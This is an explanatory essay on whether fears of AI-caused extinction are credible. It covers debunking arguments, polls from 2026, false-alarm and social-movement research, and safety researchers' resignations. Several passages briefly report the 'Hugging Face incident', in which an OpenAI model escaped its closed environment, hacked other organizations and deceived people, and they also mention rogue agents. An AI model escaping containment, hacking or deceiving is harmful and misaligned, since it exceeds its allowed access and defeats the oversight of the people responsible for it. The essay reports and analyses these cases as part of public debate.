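Some critics go further and treat the origin of the worry as a reason to reject it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Someone who makes one claims that people hold a belief because of something other than its truth, such as a longing for immortality, and would hold it even if it were false. If so, the fact that they believe it is no evidence that it is true.

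Moynihan describes an earlier dispute of this kind. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was only a disguised version of Christian hopes for the end of history. Hans Blumenberg answered in 1964 that people developed the idea after the promised end had failed to arrive. In his view, progress filled a role that religion had left empty, and people expected too much of it because religion had promised so much. An idea with this history may be exaggerated and still be partly true.

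In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) makes a debunking argument that traces speculation about superintelligence to science fiction, religiosity and "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". He also objects that Bostrom describes what a superintelligence might do without explaining how it would come to exist. This objection could reveal a flaw in Bostrom's argument, whereas the debunking argument could at most show that some people accept it for bad reasons.

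Even a completely successful debunking argument would only show that people would be equally likely to worry whether or not the danger was real, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. The worry of so many clever people would no longer count as evidence of the danger, but the argument would add no evidence that they are wrong. To succeed completely, it would also have to apply to all of them, including researchers who became worried after seeing how AI systems behave. Skeptics have motives too, since extinction is unpleasant to believe in.

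Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, finds religious parallels on both sides of the AI debate. He compares people who worry about uncontrollable AI to late medieval theologians who were troubled by a God with unlimited power. He compares those who want to build AI as fast as possible to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who rejected moral restraint to become godlike. If both sides resemble religious movements, the resemblance can't show which is right. Moynihan thinks it should make people careful about how they frame the danger, but that it doesn't show the danger is imaginary.

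### Does a good argument make appearances irrelevant?

Gray accepts that an idea's crankish appearance should count against it at first. But he says it hardly matters once you have heard the arguments, because "argument screens off evidence from authority". He takes the principle from Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), which illustrates it with a lawn sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler runs for 10 percent of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90 percent of the time that it runs. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9 percent. If you can see the sprinkler running, the chance is 90 percent, and knowing that it is night adds nothing:

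P(slippery | sprinkler and night) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

Night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler, and Yudkowsky argues that the truth of a claim likewise affects what experts believe only through the arguments and evidence for it. Someone who knows all the arguments can therefore learn very little from who believes them. For example, a valid proof should be equally convincing whether a physicist or a clown gives it.

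Yudkowsky says this works only if the listener can follow the technical case, since otherwise the arguments are "just impressive noises". He also admits that authority always matters a little, partly because experts are more likely to know of any opposing evidence. The first reader to comment objected that very few subjects offer complete technical arguments to people who can judge them, and that the arguments people give are often only a small part of what convinced them. A later reader added that people who listen to cranks also tend to think they understand everything they need to.

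Cegłowski complains that most listeners, himself included, can't judge the argument. After an hour with the robed visitors, he knows how convincing he found them but not how good their case is. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters, assuming that 1 in 10 strange arguments is sound and that odd-looking advocates are three times as common for unsound arguments as for sound ones.

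| Listener | Convinced by a sound argument | Convinced by an unsound one | Chance it is sound, once convinced | Same, if its advocates look odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can check every step | 99% | 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| Easily persuaded | 90% | 60% | 14% | 5% |

For both listeners, the worry's strangeness cuts the odds that it is correct to a third of what they were. The first listener can practically ignore this change, but it removes most of the second listener's small confidence.

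Nobody can check every step of the doom argument, so even experts fall somewhere between these two. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, says that in the early and mid-2000s there were significant gaps in the arguments that AI would go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that their supporters had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When others later published some of these counterarguments, a number of people became much more sympathetic to a slower transition. A careful reader in 2005 could therefore have understood everything in print and still not known what was missing.

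Gray is therefore right about people who can test the argument, and Cegłowski is right about most of his audience. But even an easily persuaded listener has better evidence than how the believers look, such as how well the believers' and critics' claims about AI have held up.

### The talk ten years later

Cegłowski also made several claims about AI in 2016 that people can now check.

| Claim in 2016 | How it stands in late 2026 |
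|---|---|
| AI succeeds by feeding huge amounts of data into relatively simple networks | Mostly held up, since the same recipe on a much larger scale led to today's models |
| There is no way to keep improving a trained network except by retraining it on more data | Partly overtaken, since AI can now do week-long software tasks, including work useful for building better AI |
| An AI on a server could act only by talking to people | Overtaken, since AI agents now operate computers themselves |
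| People would have to supervise a young AI for decades before it was competent enough to be dangerous | Overtaken as a claim about how slowly AI learns |
| The danger is "completely inaccessible to experiment" | Partly overtaken, since researchers can test whether today's systems resist correction, but not who would win a conflict with superintelligence |

Gray anticipated the mistake about learning. He calculated that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations, roughly what Britain's health service provides in 3.6 hours. A machine trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. In November 2026, ten years after a talk in which the speaker expected AI's childhood to last for decades, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

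One of Cegłowski's objections now supports the other side. He said that engineers can't even build a secure webcam, so they had no hope of getting a superintelligence's values right if they had only one chance. Gray replied that sensible safety research would avoid having to get everything right on the first try. By 2025, however, MIRI's leaders were arguing that developers would have to get everything right on the first try, and they gave this as a reason to expect extinction.

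In 2016, the odd-looking people who took very capable AI seriously had a better sense of where it was going than the sensible-looking critic who mocked them. This is only one comparison, and it concerns what AI can do, not whether it will turn against people. Still, it suggests that looking odd was not a reliable sign of being wrong about AI.

The worried people also look different now. Cegłowski named the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and "a whole raft of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires". A few months later, Gray listed ten AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, as evidence that the idea had respectable supporters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a later paper on managing extreme AI risks, written by Hinton, Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others, including Daniel Kahneman,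 who helped invent the outside view. Signing such a paper doesn't commit anyone to a high P(doom), and the survey also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who put his below 1 percent.

If Landau-Taylor is right that false warnings of doom also attract famous scientists, these names are only weak evidence. But to be consistent, anyone who counted the early believers' strangeness against the worry should count the later believers' respectability in its favor.

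## Do extreme claims cost the worry credibility in public debate?

The Argument's reviewer reported that some AI safety researchers think extreme positions like Yudkowsky's drive people away. A good test would have the same speaker warn some people of extinction and give others a milder warning, then compare how much each group trusted the speaker. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI. The available evidence includes polls, experiments on related questions, research on other kinds of warning, and the events of autumn 2026, when a researcher's resignation made AI extinction a major news story.

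### What people tell pollsters

Recent American polls give little evidence that the public finds the worry ridiculous. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out three weeks after the resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll from the week after the resignation. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes an earlier poll by The Argument. In March, the polling firm YouGov asked about technology in general.

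| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
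| YouGov, March 2026 | Americans | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |

Much of the spread comes from the wording. Someone who thinks extinction would be dreadful but very improbable can truthfully say they are "very concerned", so questions about concern tend to produce high figures. Answers about probability are imprecise too. Taken literally, the 17 percent who chose "almost certain" are far more pessimistic than the median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. It's hard to believe that one in six Americans meant that answer literally.

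Survey answers also depend on the conditions in the question. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults and is hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk. Half the respondents thought significant harm to humanity was very likely without safeguards. A person can agree with that and still expect safeguards to be in place.

People can worry about human survival without accepting the doom argument, which is about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

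*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the most widely reported poll of the autumn, which the Associated Press and the research organization NORC ran from September 24 to 28. Of the 2,140 adults surveyed, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The poll did not ask about extinction, so that answer could reflect fear of extinction or of more ordinary failures, such as a badly run benefits office.

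Liberals and conservatives have diverged in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent by September 2026. Warnings grew louder over those three years, but neither trend looks like a collapse in their credibility. The warnings may have persuaded liberals, or liberals may have come to distrust AI for other reasons, such as a president they oppose promoting it.

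### Believing it and caring about it

In the poll by The Argument, voters' answers about extinction were a poor guide to their political priorities. Although 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did.

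YouGov's March survey similarly found that more people were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (84 percent) and personal privacy (83 percent) than about it ending the human race (41 percent).

People may rank extinction low because they don't really believe what they tell pollsters about it. But they may also believe it and see nothing they could do about it, or assume that it is a long way off. People often neglect dangers they accept as real, for example by putting off writing a will. So a low ranking is poor evidence that the people giving the warnings lack credibility.

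Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but it wasn't clear how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it.

### Is the warning a sales pitch?

In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement on extinction risk. Critics soon objected that such warnings served the companies, whose products sound very powerful if they might end the world. That June, a *Nature* editorial argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and hindered regulation of the harms AI was already causing.

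Most Americans don't dismiss AI leaders' warnings of human extinction as marketing. In a Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune, about half said that leaders who give these warnings genuinely believe them, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. But a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24 percent had some or a lot. Together, the polls suggest that a substantial number of people think the executives mean what they say and still don't trust them.

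The charge that these warnings are marketing has some force as a point about evidence. If executives would issue the same warnings whether or not their products were dangerous, the warnings are no evidence of danger. But the commercial motive isn't entirely clear, because warnings of extinction also encourage regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. The charge also fits executives much better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants the product banned, or researchers who resign from AI companies in protest.

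The consulting firm Engagious came closest to testing whether it matters who gives the warning. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes its focus groups, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

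For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a real incident, named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other organizations and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that the July groups had treated as fearmongering seemed plausible to the August groups.

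This is suggestive, but the firm also changed other parts of the script. The August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants were soon naming *The Terminator* and *2001*. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid. If the result holds up, citing famous names seems to have worked less well than giving an example. The result doesn't show that the claim was too extreme, because the August script still included a warning that AI could threaten humanity by itself.

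In the July groups, people supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those regulations may not need to mention extinction.

### What experiments have measured

Critics of the 2023 statement also claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then measured participants' concern about different risks.

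People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. These results contradict the distraction theory, at least over the few minutes a survey takes.

American policy in 2023 was also hard to reconcile with the theory. People discussed extinction from AI in public more that spring than ever before, and President Biden's executive order on AI in October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

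Hoes and Gilardi found that readers became more worried about extinction after seeing headlines about it. This is mild evidence against a strong backlash, because readers who found the headlines absurd would presumably not have become more worried. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether people trusted or respected whoever was behind the headlines. Reading a headline once is also very different from hearing the same prediction for ten years, so the result may not hold for repeated warnings.

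People can also believe a message and still not act on it. This is the main concern of *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public awareness of AI risk, and the campaign agency Blue State. It argues that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization, and gives several psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect extinction by AI to their own lives as they can a lost job.

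The three organizations tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The organizations recommend using everyday concerns to build demand for regulation, which they expect to lead to rules that reduce AI's risks more generally.

All three have an interest in the answer, because they want the public to mobilize and at least one of them sells campaigns. That doesn't make the test wrong, and an unflattering finding about extinction messages hardly serves the interests of two of them. However, the test measured how well a theme motivates people, so it can't show that those who talk about extinction lose credibility. The recommendation also carries a risk for anyone who accepts the doom argument, because a public that mobilizes to protect jobs may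 win only job protections, such as redundancy pay, which wouldn't stop a superintelligence.

### What false alarms do to other warnings

Research on tornado warnings offers an analogy for what happens when alarms keep proving false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed an estimated 12 to 29 percent more people, other things being equal, probably because people there had learned to ignore the warnings.

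Other studies find a weaker effect. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied residents of the Carolinas whom officials had told to leave for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, a false alarm for many of them. That false alarm had little influence on whether they left when Hurricane Fran arrived less than two months later. The effect may be weaker for hurricanes because people can follow them on television for days and don't have to rely on the official warning alone.

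The most useful study for the AI debate may be LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes gave false alarms. Frequent false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but making them slightly less frequent had no significant effect. Telling people the probability of freezing improved both their trust in the advice and their decisions.

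Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, found that people initially believe a confident witness more than a hesitant one, but penalize the confident one more after learning of a mistake. If the same applies to forecasters, someone who says that AI will certainly kill everyone by a given year may gain attention now but lose more trust later than someone who gives it a 10 percent chance.

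The analogy with tornado warnings has limits. A town learns within the hour whether a tornado has come, and it hears from the same weather service every time. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with each other, and most of the catastrophes they describe were not predicted for a date that has already passed. The failed predictions that people can check are mostly about when AI would gain particular abilities, and many forecasters have recently erred on these by underestimating progress.

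### Do radicals hurt moderates?

A movement can include both people who want safety testing and people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Sociologists who study protest call the more extreme members the "radical flank" and disagree about whether they help or harm the rest. This research is about other movements, so it too applies to AI only by analogy.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people on the animal rights and climate movements. The experiments described a moderate group and varied the tactics or agenda of another group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates then looked less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical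 tactics did not increase support for the moderates.

A field study, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), found something similar. It surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

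Extremism usually hurts the radicals themselves. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that tactics such as blocking traffic or vandalism reduced support for the movements that used them. This research gives AI safety researchers little reason to fear that Yudkowsky's opinions will ruin their own reputation, and equally little reason to expect a benefit, since his agenda is radical rather than his tactics.

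Violence could also damage the worry's credibility. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, according to *Wired*. Stop AI said it remained committed to nonviolence. News reports have also connected the AI safety movement with the Zizians, a small breakaway group whose members face charges over several killings, though it's unclear whether fear of AI had anything to do with the killings. No poll seems to have measured whether these cases changed what the public thinks of people who fear AI. Studies of other movements suggest that a group that turns to violence would lose a good deal of support, but they offer less evidence about the effect on others who share its fear.

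### The autumn of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote at the start of his post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). By the next day the post had 104 million views.

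*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. CBS News put Hubinger's estimate of the risk in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also includes "Within 10 Years", but it omits that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. Even a careful speaker who attaches a probability and a condition to an extreme claim cannot control which parts other people repeat.

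Within about a week, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI. But on September 14, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. In the Politico poll, which was under way at the time, 60 percent of his 2024 voters said the risk was at least moderate.

Another poll that month, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report a poll from the same month in which 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. They note that he had resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage.

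Trump then changed his tone. On October 4 he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Trump's move was not clearly a victory for Coxon and Hubinger. He accepted guardrails, which 91 percent of Americans considered important in the Quinnipiac poll, and a politician can accept them without believing that AI might kill everyone. His unpopular record on AI in an election season might alone explain the move. The Hugging Face incident was also in the news, and on September 16 The Express Tribune carried a story about OpenAI's rogue agents alongside its report on the poll. Because the frightening claims and the incident came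 at the same time, nobody can separate their effects.

The effect on the public is just as hard to isolate, and one measure showed hardly any. In February, well before the resignation, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who said so at 63 percent. In late September Labow reported 64 percent. The answer choices differed slightly, since Pew included "not sure", but the figures make a large shift in either direction unlikely. Quinnipiac also found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53 percent, had changed little since March. Neither question was about extinction, and no poll reported here asked the same question about extinction just before and just after September 8.

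The episode shows that someone can publicly give AI a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade and still be taken seriously by much of the public. That counts against the strong claim that such estimates make a speaker a laughingstock. It is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky or MIRI, because Coxon had built these systems and Hubinger still worked for a company that sells them. Listeners may tolerate an alarming estimate from an insider that they would mock from an outsider. Hubinger's estimate was also far below MIRI's 90 percent.

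Any damage to credibility from false alarms would come later. If Hubinger's estimate is exactly 10 percent and correct, there is a 90 percent chance that people will be alive in 2036 to remember it. Many of them will probably remember it as a flat prediction, by someone at Anthropic, that AI would kill everyone by then.

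## What does the belief cost the people who hold it, and does that distort expert opinion?

Evan Hubinger publicly gave AI a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone and kept his job at Anthropic. Other researchers may fear losing theirs if they say something similar, and if they keep quiet, public statements will understate how worried experts are. If voicing the worry brings money and attention instead, those statements may overstate it.

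### Idiosyncrasy credits and weirdness points

In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed a theory of why some people can express unpopular opinions without being rejected by their group. In his theory, people earn "idiosyncrasy credits", a store of good impressions, by following the group's norms and being useful to it. Breaking a norm uses up credit. Someone with plenty can break a norm and still have influence, but someone who runs out loses their place in the group.

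Hollander tested part of this in 1960 with groups of engineering students working on a series of decision problems. One member of each group was secretly working for him and got most of the answers right. The others accepted more of this man's suggestions if he followed the group's procedures at first and only later broke them than if he broke them from the start. But the sociologists Wahrman and Pugh found the reverse in a similar experiment in 1972. The earlier the competent man broke the rules, the more influence he had, although the others liked him less.

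Peter Hurford brought the idea to the effective altruism movement in 2014 under the name "weirdness points". Hurford advised people to treat these points as a limited supply, so someone with several strange causes should push one and be conventional about everything else. In Hollander's theory the supply can grow, which suggests that a young researcher who fears AI should first become known for good ordinary work.

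Both versions predict that eminent people will speak up first. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, when he left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. His case fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because newspapers would have ignored a junior researcher who did the same.

People can also keep quiet because they fear social exclusion that never happens. Lantian, Muller and colleagues (2018), in *Stigmatized beliefs*, ran two experiments with French internet users on conspiracy theories about the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting. In the first, participants wrote a text either endorsing or criticizing the theories. In the second, they imagined either defending or criticizing them in front of an audience. In both experiments, those who took the conspiracy theorists' side were more afraid of social exclusion, at least partly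 because they expected people to think badly of them.

The experiments measured the rejection people expected, not whether a real audience rejected them. In PsyPost's *Study finds conspiracy theories are viewed as a source of social stigma* (2018), Lantian warned that ridiculing conspiracy theories, as some researchers recommend, might increase the stigma and further exclude believers. Mocking people who fear AI could likewise silence some of them without changing their minds. The stigma they face is probably much milder, since most Americans tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI and human survival. But a researcher may care more about colleagues' opinions than the public's.

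### What the worry has cost people

The best-documented costs are to careers. David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He explained why in *The Atlantic*. He says OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which he considers too dangerous now that AI is more capable (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

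OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had also canceled the launch of a model that week because the model failed its safety tests. Robinson's complaint doesn't depend on the doom argument, since someone who put the risk of extinction at 1 percent could make the same complaint. He chose to leave, so his case shows what a worried person may give up, but it doesn't show that OpenAI punishes people for worrying.

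Another case from the same week is harder to interpret. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers who, the company said, had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that OpenAI had not disclosed enough and that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal. Outsiders can't tell whether the three broke an ordinary rule or were punished for raising an alarm, and colleagues who can't tell either may decide to say less.

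Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after reporters exposed the agreements, and he kept the shares.

Some of the harm comes from acting on the belief. Nate Soares of MIRI told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he did not save for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. That makes sense for someone as sure of doom as he is, but not for most worried people. A 20 percent chance of dying before retirement lowers the expected value of a dollar saved by about a fifth. A 30-year-old American man already has a bit under a one-in-five chance of dying before 65 from ordinary causes, and saving still makes sense for him.

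*Forbes* reported the same year that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that artificial general intelligence might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so the belief led her to give up her degree but also helped her find a job.

Evidence about distress and relationships is thinner. Nobody seems to have compared the mental health or marriages of people who fear AI with those of similar people who don't. Research on climate change suggests that the distress could be considerable. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, led by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman, more than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. These were self-reports, and because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether worry caused the distress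 or the reverse.

### What the worry pays

Worried people also receive rewards, and these have grown. AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build safe AI, received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. Researchers can now build a career on preventing an AI catastrophe, with salaries, fellowships and conferences. A well-timed resignation can also make an unknown employee famous, as Jacob Coxon's did in September 2026.

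爱范儿 quotes commenters who were suspicious of Robinson's essay and wanted everyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed out. One joked that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. The commenters have a fair point, because giving up something valuable is good evidence of sincerity, and a rich employee gives up less. But wealth also removes a reason to keep quiet, so rich employees may be the first to say what poorer ones also think. Even a sincere employee can be wrong about the risk.

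Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Bengio asked the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work to leave too, in an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also says that LawZero and similar groups need more people, so the letter is partly a recruitment pitch.

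If many people took Bengio's advice, opinion inside the companies would become harder to judge. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried and half of them leave. The worried share of the remaining researchers falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider surveying the staff later might conclude that the people closest to the technology had become calmer. The departures could also make the company less careful, which is the best reason to ignore his advice.

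### Where doubt is the unpopular view

In communities organized around the danger of AI, skeptics can be the ones who suffer for their views. In 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticizing how their field studied existential risk. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish it and whether funders would stop supporting them. They weren't dismissing the danger of AI, so someone who did might have expected worse. Their account gives only one side of these disagreements.

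Some funders have paid for disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to essays that could change its views on AI, and most of the six winners argued for a lower risk or a later date. But a prize doesn't provide years of steady work. A young researcher who concludes that AI doom is very unlikely has little reason to spend a career on it, and will probably move to another subject. Those who remain will then be more worried on average, even if nobody was pressured.

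Fear of disapproval can therefore lead AI researchers to hide worry about AI risk in some settings and skepticism about it in others. There isn't enough data to say whether being worried or being skeptical harms a researcher more overall.

### The smoke-filled room

Even small social costs can have large effects if people take their cues from one another. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated this in 1968. They had male Columbia University students fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, fed smoke into the room through a wall vent, and waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

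| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% (18 of 24) |
| Three students | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% (1 of 10) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Students who hadn't reported it said afterward that they had decided it wasn't a fire but something else, such as steam or vapor from the air conditioning.

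One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each thinks that few others do. Each student felt uneasy but tried to look calm, and saw others who looked calm for the same reason. The students may also have left it to someone else to act. With only eight groups of three, the exact percentages are imprecise. Groups aren't always passive. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. A fight is hard to mistake for anything else, but smoke from a vent or strange behavior from a chatbot might be harmless.

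### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, which is often a drill or a fault. But once an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought there would never be such an alarm for AI. People would always be able to dispute the signs, and respected researchers would keep saying the danger was decades away until it was very close.

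Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 with "Beyond fire alarms". She doubted that real alarms work mainly by removing embarrassment. She also pointed out that people respond to many large dangers, though hardly any of these have an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. A group can start to act after something less dramatic, such as one person saying they are worried or finding out what the others think. If she is right, the lack of a single decisive event matters less than Yudkowsky supposed, and surveys of researchers can do part of what an alarm does.

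Events since then support Grace's view that people would start talking. Bengio writes that in autumn 2026 he briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, and that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. Nobody in the industry can still think they are alone in worrying. Yet the companies have kept building more capable systems, so something other than pluralistic ignorance must be keeping people from acting on their worries.

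Bengio quotes Coxon as saying that his former colleagues "have accepted that the whole race is happening" and try to make their own work as safe as they can. If that is accurate, they know that others are worried and believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. A student in Latané and Darley's smoke experiment could fix the problem by telling someone, but a company that stops building AI may only fall behind the others. Coxon is a single witness who had just resigned in protest, but his account fits what the companies' leaders say about competition.

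### Did the 2023 statement reveal concern or create it?

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If pluralistic ignorance had kept them quiet, the statement revealed a concern that already existed. The signatures of famous people may instead have made others worry for the first time.

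Surveys suggest that much of the concern predated the statement. AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers how likely it is that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent in 2016, in 2022 and in autumn 2023, a few months after the statement. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 48 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

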